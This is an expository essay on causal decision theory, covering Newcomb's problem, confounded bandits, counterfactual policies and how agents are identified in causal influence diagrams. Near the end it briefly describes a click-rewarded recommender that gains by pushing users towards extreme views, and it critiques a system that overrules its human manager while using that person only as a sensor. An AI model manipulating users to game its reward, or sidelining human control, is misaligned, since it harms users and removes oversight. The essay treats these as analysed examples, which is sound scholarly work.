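Alison Fernandes (2016) gives a more modest account of what deliberation requires in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*. On this account, a person's beliefs must not settle how they will decide, but the decision must settle what they will do. The smoker can believe that the decision has causes, including genetic ones, as long as those beliefs leave it open. This explains why people reasonably think they are free to take either option, without requiring any gap in the laws of nature.

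Fernandes also uses deliberation to explain causation. On this account, A is a cause of B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in a proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For example, carrying an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to carry it for that purpose would be good evidence that she will stay dry. Fernandes's article *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* presents this as a way to fit causes into a physical world whose fundamental laws don't clearly involve them.

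On this account, smoking in Fisher's story doesn't cause cancer if proper deliberation removes the evidence that smoking gives about the gene. Following Price, Fernandes argues that deliberation undermines evidence about the past because deliberation comes before the decision. For example, someone might abstain in order not to have the gene. Carriers and non-carriers have the same reason to try this, so a decision made for that reason is little evidence of whether the person has the gene.

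Fernandes objects that Woodward explains causation and control in the same terms, and so can't explain why causes matter to people who want control. The deliberative account can, because it defines causes by their usefulness to someone deciding. But it depends on what counts as "proper" deliberation. If a gene can influence how people weigh reasons, even careful deliberation may be evidence of whether someone has the gene. Excluding such deliberation as improper would bring back a requirement close to Woodward's.

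Some decision theorists leave out the forecast. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, calls this the principle of "no probabilities for acts". The reasoning is that while someone is deciding, a belief about which option they will choose plays no part in the decision, so the model shouldn't contain it. The smoker then has two distributions over the gene and cancer, one for smoking and one for abstaining, instead of one joint distribution over all the variables.

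The model has no probabilities for smoking while the choice is open, so the choice can't have causes in the model. An arrow from the gene to smoking would require a probability of smoking given the gene. This justifies the surgery that removes the arrow better than the claim that choices are interventions does. The smoker drops the arrow because they have no use for it while deciding, but an observer can keep it.

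We still need a causal model if we leave out these probabilities. As Pearl notes, if actions only label different distributions, the distributions for action A and action B don't determine the distribution for doing both. A smoker who knew the separate effects of quitting and of taking a drug still couldn't work out their combined effect. A causal graph lets us work it out by replacing both mechanisms at once.

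Spohn also sees a difficulty with the principle. People often predict their own actions, such as brushing their teeth tonight. If the action is under their control, they assume that they will still see reason to do it. So they are predicting a future decision, and a model that includes such predictions needs variables for both the decision and the action.

### A predictor instead of a gene

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, replaces the gene with a highly accurate predictor who has studied the agent. You stand in front of a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

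Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take both. Conditioning on the choice gives an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Intervening on the choice can't change the prediction, so if the million is there with probability p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

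In Newcomb's problem, it is harder to regard your choice as an intervention. As Stern explains, that means treating the predictor as unable to predict your choice, and you have no reason to think you are an exception. The thought experiment with 1,000 causal reasoners also ends differently. In the gene case, the correlation between smoking and cancer disappeared once everyone reasoned causally and smoked. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can foresee that people will reason causally and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and most of them get $1,000.

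Causal decision theorists usually answer that the game rewards irrationality and that the contents of the box are fixed before anyone chooses. Spohn accepted this answer for decades but later found it self-pitying.

Someone who accepts Pearl's surgery still has to decide which variable to intervene on. The blog post *Decision theory* notes that there are at least three plausible ways to represent the agent's possible choices in the graph, and intervening on the physical action, here taking the boxes, is only one of them. Spohn's proposal amounts to placing the choice earlier, at the decision that causes the action.

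### Putting the decision in the graph

Spohn adds a variable for the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls a graph with such a variable reflexive. In Newcomb's problem there are two candidates:

```
late decision:    prediction  ←  X  →  decision  →  choice

early decision:   prediction  ←  decision  →  choice
```

In the first graph, something else about you, X, causes both the prediction and the decision. Your decision doesn't affect the prediction, so you should take both boxes. In the second graph, the decision is the common cause. Deciding on one box makes the predictor likely to put the million there, so causal decision theory recommends one box. Every arrow runs forward in time. The expected amounts are again $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, but now they are the effects of a decision.

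The choice of which variable to intervene on matters for smokers too. In a variant that Spohn describes, smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes cancer by some other route. Suppose half of all people decide to smoke and then do, and that the risk of cancer is 50% for those who decide to smoke and 20% for those who decide against it. The cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers would then match those in the case of Fisher's gene, and intervening on smoking would again give 35% either way. But intervening on the decision gives 50% or 20%, so a rational person should decide not to smoke. In Fisher's own story, Spohn still recommends smoking, because there the common cause is the gene and not the decision.

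Spohn finds the early decision easiest to defend in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you feel awful for a few hours. If a brain scanner detects the intention, you get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't honestly form the intention tonight. Spohn answers that the scientist asks for a decision tonight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. The decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of feeling ill.

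Spohn then derives an ordinary decision graph from the reflexive one by removing the decision variable. Removing a common cause normally leaves an arrow from the earlier of its two effects to the later one, here from the prediction to the choice. The usual surgery would then delete that arrow, since it points into an open choice. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the choice to the prediction, so surgery leaves it in place. The arrow points backwards in time, but he reads it as the trace of a hidden common cause, not as backward causation. His reason is that the timing of the prediction makes no difference to the causal structure. This is consistent, but the new rule only carries over the reflexive graph's recommendation, which depends on the decision having come early enough to influence the predictor.

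That is the main objection, and Spohn concedes that it may be the weak part of his account. In the toxin puzzle, you hear the offer before the deadline, but in Newcomb's problem you may first hear of the game after the prediction has been made. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to one box all along without thinking about it, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. Deliberation would then reveal a decision that already exists. This does little to help someone who is still undecided in front of the boxes. If they were already committed to one box, they have nothing left to decide, and if they weren't, deciding on one box now is too late to put the million in it.

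## Students and gamblers whose own inclination carries information

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor learns about you by predicting your choice. You can sometimes learn from your choice too, by noticing what you are inclined to do before you act. This inclination is your natural choice, the action you would take if nobody interfered and you did not reconsider.

Pearl described an extreme case in 2013. Researchers compare two schools, A and B. They assign 200 students at random, 100 to each school, and let another 200 choose for themselves. Of these, 100 choose A and 100 choose B. After a year, everyone takes the same state exam:

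| Pass rate | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose the school | 0% | 0% |
| Students assigned at random | 50% | 50% |

Pearl suggests a possible explanation. The exam covers mathematics and history, but school A neglects mathematics and school B neglects history. Students choose the school that teaches what they are already good at, so they never learn the other subject. Random assignment sends half of them to the school that teaches the subject they lack.

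Now consider Joe, who is about to choose A. He will fail there, like everyone else who chose it. To work out how he would do at B, look at the 100 students whom the researchers assigned to B. About 50 of them would have chosen B anyway, and students who choose B fail. But 50 of the 100 passed, so these must be the ones who would have chosen A. Joe would therefore pass at B. If p is the pass rate at B among students inclined towards A, then

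P(pass at B) = P(inclined to A) · p + P(inclined to B) · P(pass | chose B)
0.5 = 0.5 · p + 0.5 · 0
p = 1.

This calculation assumes consistency, meaning that students who would have chosen B do equally well there whether they choose it or the researchers assign them to it. It also assumes the two groups of 200 have the same mix of inclinations, which random selection ensures apart from chance differences. It works only for two options. With a third school, the students assigned to B against their inclination would include some who preferred each of the other two schools, and one equation couldn't separate those two groups.

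In statistics, the effect of treatment on the treated compares outcomes with and without a treatment among the people who would naturally take it. For students who choose A, going to A instead of B lowers the pass rate from 100% to 0%, although the average effect across all students is zero.

The randomised trial alone couldn't show this. Its results would be the same if half the students could pass at either school and the other half at neither. Adding the students who chose for themselves rules this out and implies that every student would pass at exactly one school. (The data settle what would happen to each individual only because the percentages are so extreme.)

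### The paradox of inevitable regret

Suppose all the students read these results before they enrol. A student inclined towards A sees that B would be better and decides on B. But the student is now about to choose B, and according to the data, such students fail at B and would have passed at A. Changing back to A restarts the argument. The student seems to do best by tossing a coin.

Pearl answers that the students in the data chose without knowing the results. A student persuaded by the results is no longer comparable with them, so the earlier students' failure at B doesn't show that this student would fail there. A student who dismisses the results, perhaps out of confidence in their exam technique, remains comparable and will fail, but feels no dilemma. Pearl concludes that Joe should switch from A to B when he is first about to choose A. Pearl does not say what Joe should do once Joe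 has seen where the reasoning leads, because seeing this may make the data inapplicable to him.

This stops the regress but also casts doubt on the first switch. If reading the results makes Joe unlike the students in the study, it isn't clear why he should believe he would pass at B.

The solution is to keep Joe's two inclinations apart. He was inclined towards A before he read anything, and in this respect he is still like the students who chose A. If Pearl's explanation is right, that inclination is a sign that Joe is good at history and weak at mathematics, and it remains a sign of this after he decides on B. His new intention to go to B comes from reading a table, so it isn't a sign that he is good at mathematics. Joe should use the first inclination, ignore the second and go to B. (This doesn't conflict with Pearl's advice against treating an act as evidence of its motives while deciding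 on it, because the inclination has already occurred.)

Dawid distinguishes two kinds of exchangeability. Pre-treatment exchangeability means that if everyone received the same treatment, you would have no reason to expect different results from different people. Post-treatment exchangeability means that if you took a treatment, you would be like the people who actually received it. Someone who didn't know Joe's inclination could regard him as pre-treatment exchangeable with all 400 students, but the 100 who chose B would still be a poor guide to how he would do there.

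Pearl's caution is still justified in one respect. The 100% pass rate at B comes from students whom the researchers sent there, not from students who had changed their minds. Under the explanation about mathematics and history, this makes no difference. But the same four percentages would result if students stopped working once they got the school they wanted and worked hard at a school they didn't want. A student who gladly switched to B after reading the results might then stop working there too. Joe can rely on the figure only if he knows something about why the students failed.

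### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, turned this kind of reasoning into a decision rule. Their example is a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Gamblers are drunk half of the time, and the lights blink half of the time, independently. Sober gamblers prefer M1 when the lights are off and M2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the reverse. They don't know that they have this habit, but the casino does. Its machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning. An asterisk marks the machine that the gambler would naturally choose:

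| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Each of the four situations occurs a quarter of the time, so the average chances of winning are:

- Following one's inclination: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 15%
- Always playing M1: (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 30%
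- Always playing M2: (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 30%
- Going against one's inclination: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 45%

Tossing a coin also gives 30%, the minimum that the law requires. State inspectors pay gamblers from the floor to play a randomly chosen machine and find that the casino complies, while ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

A gambler could work out the 45% without knowing anything about the lights or the sensors. As with the schools, half of the people the inspectors sent to M2 would have played it anyway, and that half won 15% of the time. The equation 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × p then gives p = 0.45 for the rest. Going against one's inclination is also the better option in every column of the table, so even a gambler who could see the lights and had a breathalyser couldn't do better.

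A multi-armed bandit problem is the task of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. Standard algorithms look for the machine that pays best when the algorithm does the choosing, so they compare E[Y | do(X = M1)] with E[Y | do(X = M2)], where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Both are 0.30 here, so neither machine is better by this measure. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested four standard algorithms, and none did better than choosing at random.

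### Interrupting the gambler

Their alternative is the regret decision criterion. An agent inclined towards x should take the action a that maximises

E[Y_{X=a} | X = x].

Here Y_{X=a} is the result the agent would get by doing a, and the condition X = x refers to the agent's natural choice. The values a and x can differ without contradiction because the agent's inclination comes from the undisturbed copy in a twin model, while the result comes from the copy in which an intervention sets the action. In the casino, an agent inclined towards M1 compares 0.15 for M1 with 0.45 for M2 and plays M2.

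To apply the rule, the agent has to find out what it would naturally choose without acting on that choice. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose interrupting the agent just before it acts, recording what it was about to do, and only then letting it deliberate. While learning, the agent can try every option at random within each group of cases with the same recorded intention. This also works for three or more options, where subtracting one group from another fails.

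They tested the idea with Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that draws a plausible payout for each machine from its current beliefs, plays the machine with the highest draw and updates its beliefs. They compared three versions over 1,000 plays and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The figures are for regret, the number of wins lost compared with a player who always knows the better machine:

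| Version | Casino | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Also records the inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Records the inclination and starts with data on ordinary gamblers | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the casino, the standard version wins 30% of the time instead of 45%, as the payouts imply. This loss of 0.15 per play adds up to 150 over 1,000 plays.

In the second example, every gambler should play the machine they are not inclined to choose. Gamblers inclined towards M1 win 40% of the time on it but would win 60% on M2. Those inclined towards M2 win 15% of the time on it but would win 30% on M1. Passive observation therefore favours M1, while an experiment that assigns the machines favours M2, with a win rate of 37.5% against 35% for M1. If everyone switched, they would win 45% of the time on average, more than if everyone played M2.

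### How much of this is causal?

The machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) published its reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. One reviewer called it a strong assumption that somebody can measure a player's intention before the player acts. If that is possible, the reviewer added, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the algorithm sees some relevant information before each choice. Another reviewer noted that a player could do well in the casino by choosing between following their inclination and going against it, instead of choosing between the two machines.

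The simulations largely support the first reviewer. Just recording the inclination recovers about 139 of the 150 lost wins. The causal version recovers another 10, partly because it starts with data on ordinary gamblers. It also gives a handicap to whichever machine currently looks worse. The reviewer asked why the version that only records the inclination didn't get the same initial data, which would probably have closed most of the gap.

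In their reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl accept that a contextual algorithm can solve the problem by treating intent as context, and call this the essence of their proposal. They add that when there are only two options, the effect of going against one's inclination can be calculated from data on what people chose and data from a randomised trial, without recording the inclinations of the trial's participants. The school example works this way, since the researchers never asked the assigned students which school they would have preferred. This is the better defence of the causal approach, because a contextual algorithm can't use unrecorded inclinations.

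A natural choice also differs in meaning from an ordinary context such as the weather. In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues point out that an ordinary context is the same whether or not anyone intervenes, whereas a natural choice normally determines the action, and an ordinary intervention removes that choice from the model. Their modified algorithm nevertheless handles intention as one could handle any other context, by running a separate copy of a standard algorithm for each possible intention.

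### A system that overrules its user

The 2026 introduction generalises the casino rule to what it calls counterfactual policies. Such a policy, written π(x | x′), takes the natural choice x′ as its input and produces the action x. With U for the unobserved factors, the model becomes:

X′ = f(U)
X is drawn from π(X | X′)
Y = g(X, U)

A counterfactual policy keeps the function f, which do(X = x) removes. The policy takes the output of f as input, and only the action the policy selects affects the outcome. The model therefore contains both what the agent was going to do and what it did, as von Wright's account of action required.

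The best counterfactual policy can never do worse than the best policy that ignores inclinations, because counterfactual policies include those that ignore them. It can do better only if something unobserved affects both the natural choice and the outcome. In some environments, such as the casino, an algorithm that ignores inclinations keeps losing a fixed amount per play however long it learns, while one that uses them can reduce its average loss per play towards zero.

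*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) gives a test that uses only the graph. If the natural choice is separated from the outcome, observing it has no value. Observing it can also have no value when the two are not separated. Under Fisher's hypothesis about smoking, for example, an inclination to smoke is informative about cancer but useless for deciding whether to smoke. An inclination can change the advice only if the effect of the action differs between people with different inclinations, as it does in the casino.

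Bareinboim and colleagues extend the method to sequences of decisions, using the example of a shop manager who looks at the stock and intends either to reorder or not. The manager also responds to factors that the ordering system can't observe. In their numerical version, the expected reward is 0.9 whenever the system does the opposite of what the manager intends and 0.1 whenever it does the same, so the best policy is always to overrule the manager.

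They call this system semi-autonomous because it needs a manager whose intentions it can read. A fully autonomous system would do without the manager but would earn less. To study this trade-off, they define hybrid policies, which choose at each step whether to consult the person's intention but may do so only for a limited share of the time. For example, a self-driving car might be allowed to use the driver's input for at most 10% of a journey. In their simulations, a 10% limit improved only slightly on full autonomy, a 90% limit did almost as well as always consulting the person, and a 50% limit fell in between.

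Such policies are hard to calculate because the system's action must not depend on the intention whenever the system is in autonomous mode. This constraint turns a linear optimisation problem into one that is neither linear nor convex.

Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that human intuition should stay "in the loop" as long as it has access to information about the task, even after the system has finished learning. This is correct about information, but people usually want humans in the loop so that they have some control, and this manager has none. The system uses the manager as a sensor for things it can't measure. A better sensor would make the manager unnecessary, just as a breathalyser and a view of the lights could replace the gambler's intuition in the casino.

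### Two variables for one treatment

Statisticians had their own reasons for separating the treatment a person would receive if nobody intervened from the treatment they do receive. Dawid calls the first T\*, the intention-to-treat variable, and the second T. (In clinical trials, "intention to treat" usually means instead analysing patients according to the treatment the trial assigned to them.) T equals T\* if the regime indicator is idle, and equals t if the indicator is set to t, whatever T\* was.

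Dawid assumes that T\* has the same distribution in every regime because it is settled before anyone intervenes. To use observational data for a decision, he also needs the outcome to depend only on the treatment actually received, not on T\* or the regime. This second assumption fails in the casino, where gamblers whom an inspector sends to M1 win 15% of the time if they were already inclined towards it and 45% of the time if they were not.

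Thomas Richardson and James Robins show in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* why T\* is needed even to define confounding. In their example, a manufacturer finds that people who take its dietary supplement have lower cholesterol. It hires a company to run a randomised trial and makes clear that it wants the same result. The company rigs the measuring software so that the trial matches the earlier study. Outcomes then depend on treatment in the same way in both regimes, as they would if the supplement worked and nothing confounded the first study.

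We can't distinguish the two situations using a model with only the treatment and the regime indicator. With T\* in the model, we can ask whether, among people assigned to take the supplement, those who would have taken it anyway have different cholesterol from those who would not. If they do, something affects both people's inclination to take the supplement and their cholesterol.

Dawid regards T\* as a temporary aid and aims to remove it at the end, because graphs without it are enough for comparing fixed interventions. Richardson and Robins would rather keep T\* and drop T, which the regime indicator and T\* already determine. The casino example supports their view, at least for decisions by people who know their own inclination. The machines do not differ under fixed interventions, so the possible gain is visible only when T\* is included. Their other complaint, about the effect of treatment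 on the treated, is less clear-cut. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, already included that effect among the framework's applications, so the disagreement is about which variables belong in the finished model.

Richardson and Robins use graphs of their own, single-world intervention graphs, which split the node for a treatment into two halves. One half is the natural value and keeps the arrows that point into the treatment. The other is the assigned value and keeps the arrows that point out of it. For the casino, where U stands for drunkenness and blinking, the split looks like this:

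```
before:   X ← U → Y        X → Y

after:    X ← U → Y(x)     x → Y(x)
```

In the second graph, X is the machine the gambler was going to play, x is the machine somebody assigns, and Y(x) is the result on the assigned machine. No arrow connects X to x, but X and Y(x) still share the cause U, so the graph shows directly that a gambler's inclination carries information about how they will do on either machine.

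Richardson and Robins contrast this with the do-operator, under which intervening on a variable precludes observing its natural value. In their approach, a researcher could in principle observe the natural value and intervene an instant later, before that value has any effects. They also assume that assigning a variable the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing, which is the consistency assumption from the school example.

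Split graphs need weaker assumptions than twin models. Each graph concerns a single assigned value, so it doesn't specify how a gambler's result on M1 relates to the same gambler's result on M2. No experiment can reveal that relation in general, as Dawid's example of patients with two noise terms showed. The casino rule can be worked out without it, because a researcher can record people's inclinations, assign them machines at random and count the wins.

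A gambler who wants only to win uses the inclination purely as evidence. The gambler's utility doesn't depend on what would have happened under another action. Utilities that do are the subject of a dispute about whether decisions should rely on counterfactuals at all. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn have rejected counterfactual decision-making as "dangerously misguided". The paper's response is that statisticians shouldn't prescribe what decision-makers may care about.

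With several actions, the natural value becomes harder to interpret. Skalnes imagines a driver, Doc, and a computer in the steering wheel, Rob, which senses what Doc is about to do and has the final say. Suppose Doc signals and then turns. If Rob changes the signal, Rob observes only the turn Doc chooses after that change, which may differ from the turn Doc would have made if left alone. Rob can still learn which policy works best by trying different ones. But Rob can't tell directly from the records how a driver who would naturally have signalled left and turned left would have fared by signalling right and turning right, and Skalnes leaves open whether Rob could work this out.

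A further refinement, in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), lets an agent send different values of a variable to different effects of that variable. This can't lower the best achievable reward, since the agent may still send the same value to all of them.

### When nobody can record the inclination

All these methods need the agent's inclination to stay the same while someone records it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl told the reviewers that this is not a strong assumption in many settings, because one can interrupt the agent. The 2026 introduction acknowledges that an agent may change its mind several times while deliberating, and counts only the final decision as the natural choice.

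This works well for a computer program, whose selected action an engineer can log before the program carries it out, but less well for people. A gambler who knows that somebody will stop them and send them to the other machine has a reason to walk towards the machine they don't want. If gamblers did this, their inclination would no longer reveal whether they were drunk or the lights were blinking, and the 45% would disappear. The policy would have changed the mechanism that produces its own input, so modularity would fail. This is the same regress as the students', with the casino's policy in place of the published results.

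It helps to detect the inclination without asking about it. Rob senses the pressure on the wheel, so Doc doesn't need to reflect on anything. Skalnes assumes that the sensor is accurate and that road conditions don't change before Rob acts. Even so, a driver who notices that the car always does the opposite will soon start steering the wrong way on purpose.

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) argue in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* that overruling the natural choice of a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the data for the regret decision criterion may not exist. They study an algorithm that only recommends treatments and then observes whether patients follow its advice. Noncompliance is common, as about half of patients with chronic illnesses don't take their prescribed medicine.

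When the choice is between treatment and no treatment, patients fall into four types. Always-takers take the treatment whatever the recommendation, never-takers always refuse it, compliers follow the recommendation, and defiers do the opposite. The algorithm can't identify a patient's type, since someone who takes a recommended treatment may be a complier or an always-taker. But each observation rules out two of the four types, so it partly reveals the patient's inclination.

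This information can mislead. In an example from Della Penna and colleagues, rich patients are healthy and always take a treatment, while poor patients are less healthy and take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Suppose that half of the patients are rich, that wellbeing without treatment is 1 for the rich and 0 for the poor, and that the algorithm recommends the treatment half of the time. There are three ways of crediting the results:

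| Results credited to | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm recommended | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| What the patient did | 0.42 | 0 |
| What the algorithm recommended, if the patient did it | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the first method correctly finds that recommending the treatment does harm. The other two mostly compare rich patients with poor ones. But the first method learns slowly when many patients ignore the advice, and in other populations one of the other two does better.

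Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine the methods. One of their algorithms runs all three and learns which to follow. In simulations based on data from the International Stroke Trial, it saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment did, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance. The gain is modest, partly because the algorithm observes a patient's compliance only after giving its advice, whereas the casino's gamblers reveal their inclination before they play. A patient's compliance can therefore improve recommendations only for later patients.

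## A mouse that would act differently if the world worked differently

Gamblers who know that somebody will overrule their choice of machine may choose differently, in which case modularity fails. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use failures of this kind to define agents. On their definition, a system is an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy.

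A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. The firm's price and the rock's size may both be ideal in current conditions, so we can't tell whether the firm or the rock is an agent without changing those conditions or working out what would happen if they changed.

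### A decision without a function

Kenton and colleagues represent agents with causal influence diagrams, which also underlie some definitions of intention. Such a diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of variables:

- Decision variables, drawn as squares, are the ones the agent controls.
- Chance variables, drawn as circles, have ordinary mechanisms.
- Utility variables, drawn as diamonds, measure how well things turn out for the agent.

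As in the diagrams of the heater, a decision has no function until a policy supplies one. A rational agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility:

π\* = argmax_π E_π[U]

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it was heading for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

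| Mouse heads | Gets cheese on the right | Gets cheese on the left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.70 |
| Left | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.30 |

The mouse therefore goes right to get the cheese, but the diagram, D → X → U, has no arrow from the cheese back to the decision. The mouse considers its goal when it compares policies, before it adopts one. This avoids the loop that arose when the household's intention responded to the temperature it produced.

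Once the mouse has chosen, the diagram becomes an ordinary SCM with the function D = right. But this SCM equally well describes a mouse that always turns right out of habit. The heater rule H = 1 − W had the same weakness. To keep the purpose in the model, we also need to represent how the policy depends on everything else.

### Variables for mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues do this by giving every ordinary variable a second variable that stands for its mechanism. For the mouse, these mechanism variables are its policy, the slipperiness of the floor (p) and the placing of the cheese (q):

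```
                ┌────────────────────────┐
                ↓                        │
mechanisms:   policy   ←    floor      cheese
                ↓             ↓          ↓
variables:      D      →      X     →    U
```

Dawid used a similar graph in 2002, but without arrows between the mechanisms, and those arrows are the important part here. The mouse gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if it goes right, and with one minus that probability if it goes left. So going right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it.

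| Floor (p) | Cheese (q) | Best policy | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | right | 0.58 |

If somebody moves the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change switches to the left. It also switches if the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side (p = 0.25). A small change such as p = 0.6 does not alter the policy, so an experimenter who tried only small changes could miss the arrow.

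The arrow from the cheese to the policy runs from the effect side of the graph to the action side. It creates no cycle because it starts from how the cheese is placed in general, rather than from whether the mouse gets it on a particular trial. Kenton and colleagues connect this arrow with Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that agents let the future influence the past through the agents' model of the future.

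The same method distinguishes a household that follows H = 1 − W for comfort from one that follows it to protect its pipes. If a plumber insulates the pipes so that they can't freeze, only the first household will keep heating.

Many methods in machine learning assume modularity, and also that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. In the standard example, countries differ in altitude, but the same physical law relates altitude to temperature everywhere. The mouse violates both assumptions. Its policy changes with the floor, and anyone who sees a well-informed mouse go left can infer that p and q are on opposite sides of one half. Kenton and colleagues conclude that these methods are suitable only for data from systems without agents, which probably rules out their use in much of sociology.

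Modularity still holds in their model, but one level up. Changing the floor changes the policy but not the way the mouse turns p and q into a policy. An intervention on the floor's mechanism variable therefore works like any other, and the policy changes because it is downstream of that variable. If a bad fall also made the mouse more cautious in general, the model would need another layer.

### Discovering the agent

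So far, the modeller has known in advance that the mouse is the agent. Kenton and colleagues also give a three-step procedure for identifying the agent from experiments.

1. **Draw the arrows.** Take any two variables, including mechanism variables, and hold all the others fixed by intervention. Vary one of the two and see whether the other responds. With q fixed at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 changes the mouse's policy, so there is an arrow from the floor to the policy. Forcing a new policy on the mouse doesn't change the ice, so there is no arrow the other way.

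2. **Find out what the agent cares about for its own sake.** An arrow from one mechanism to another is "terminal" if it passes two tests. It must remain when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects anything downstream, and it must disappear when the second mechanism's variable no longer does. The arrow from the cheese to the policy passes both. U has nothing downstream to cut off, and if the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese. The arrow from the floor to the policy fails the first test. If the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, it stops caring about the ice.

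3. **Convert the result into an influence diagram.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Finally, remove the mechanism variables.

For the mouse, the procedure correctly classifies D as a decision, X as a chance variable and U as a utility. This shows that the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way to get it.

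The first two steps require experimenters to be able to intervene on every variable and every mechanism, and to cut any variable off from its causes. For the conversion, Kenton and colleagues prove that the resulting diagram is correct under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another and separate from those of other agents.
- Agents choose the best policy in every situation, even after experimenters have changed the mechanisms.
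- Agents break ties in a fixed order. At p = 0.5 both directions are equally good, and a mouse that switched for no reason would appear to be responding to something.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The proof that the procedure never labels other variables as decisions relies directly on the assumption about terminal arrows. That assumption is close to the definition, so the theorem does little to show whether the definition is right. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

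The assumption that agents are separate excludes some ordinary cases. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff and Bob's choice affects only Ann's. Ann might still choose her policy to influence Bob's policy, but the assumptions exclude such strategies, and the procedure labels her choice a chance variable.

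A third algorithm does the reverse, deriving the arrows between mechanisms from an influence diagram. It draws an arrow from a mechanism to a policy if changing that mechanism could change which policy is best. This undoes the conversion only if decisions are the only variables whose mechanisms respond to other mechanisms.

A content-recommendation system that earns a reward for clicks can benefit from pushing users towards extreme views, because their clicks are then easier to predict. Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. According to the influence diagram for this proposal, the system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, the way people's opinions respond to recommendations affects the model, and therefore the reward and the policy.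 The diagram is the same whether or not the model was built this way, so we can't tell from the diagram whether the proposal is safe.

### Two answers to the same change

Suppose the floor becomes more slippery, and p falls from 0.75 to 0.25. If the mouse knows about this before it fixes its policy, it goes left and gets the cheese 70% of the time. If it doesn't know, it still goes right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. The first case is called a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention.

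Repeated trials make the difference easier to see. If experimenters change the floor on every trial, the mouse learns of the change and adapts, so they have intervened on the mechanism variable. If they let the mouse learn on the old floor and change the floor for just one trial, they have intervened only on the mouse's movement in that trial.

In an ordinary SCM without mechanism variables, replacing the function for X leaves the function for D unchanged, which gives the 30%. This figure is correct if the mouse hasn't noticed the change, but wrong for anyone planning to change the floor permanently.

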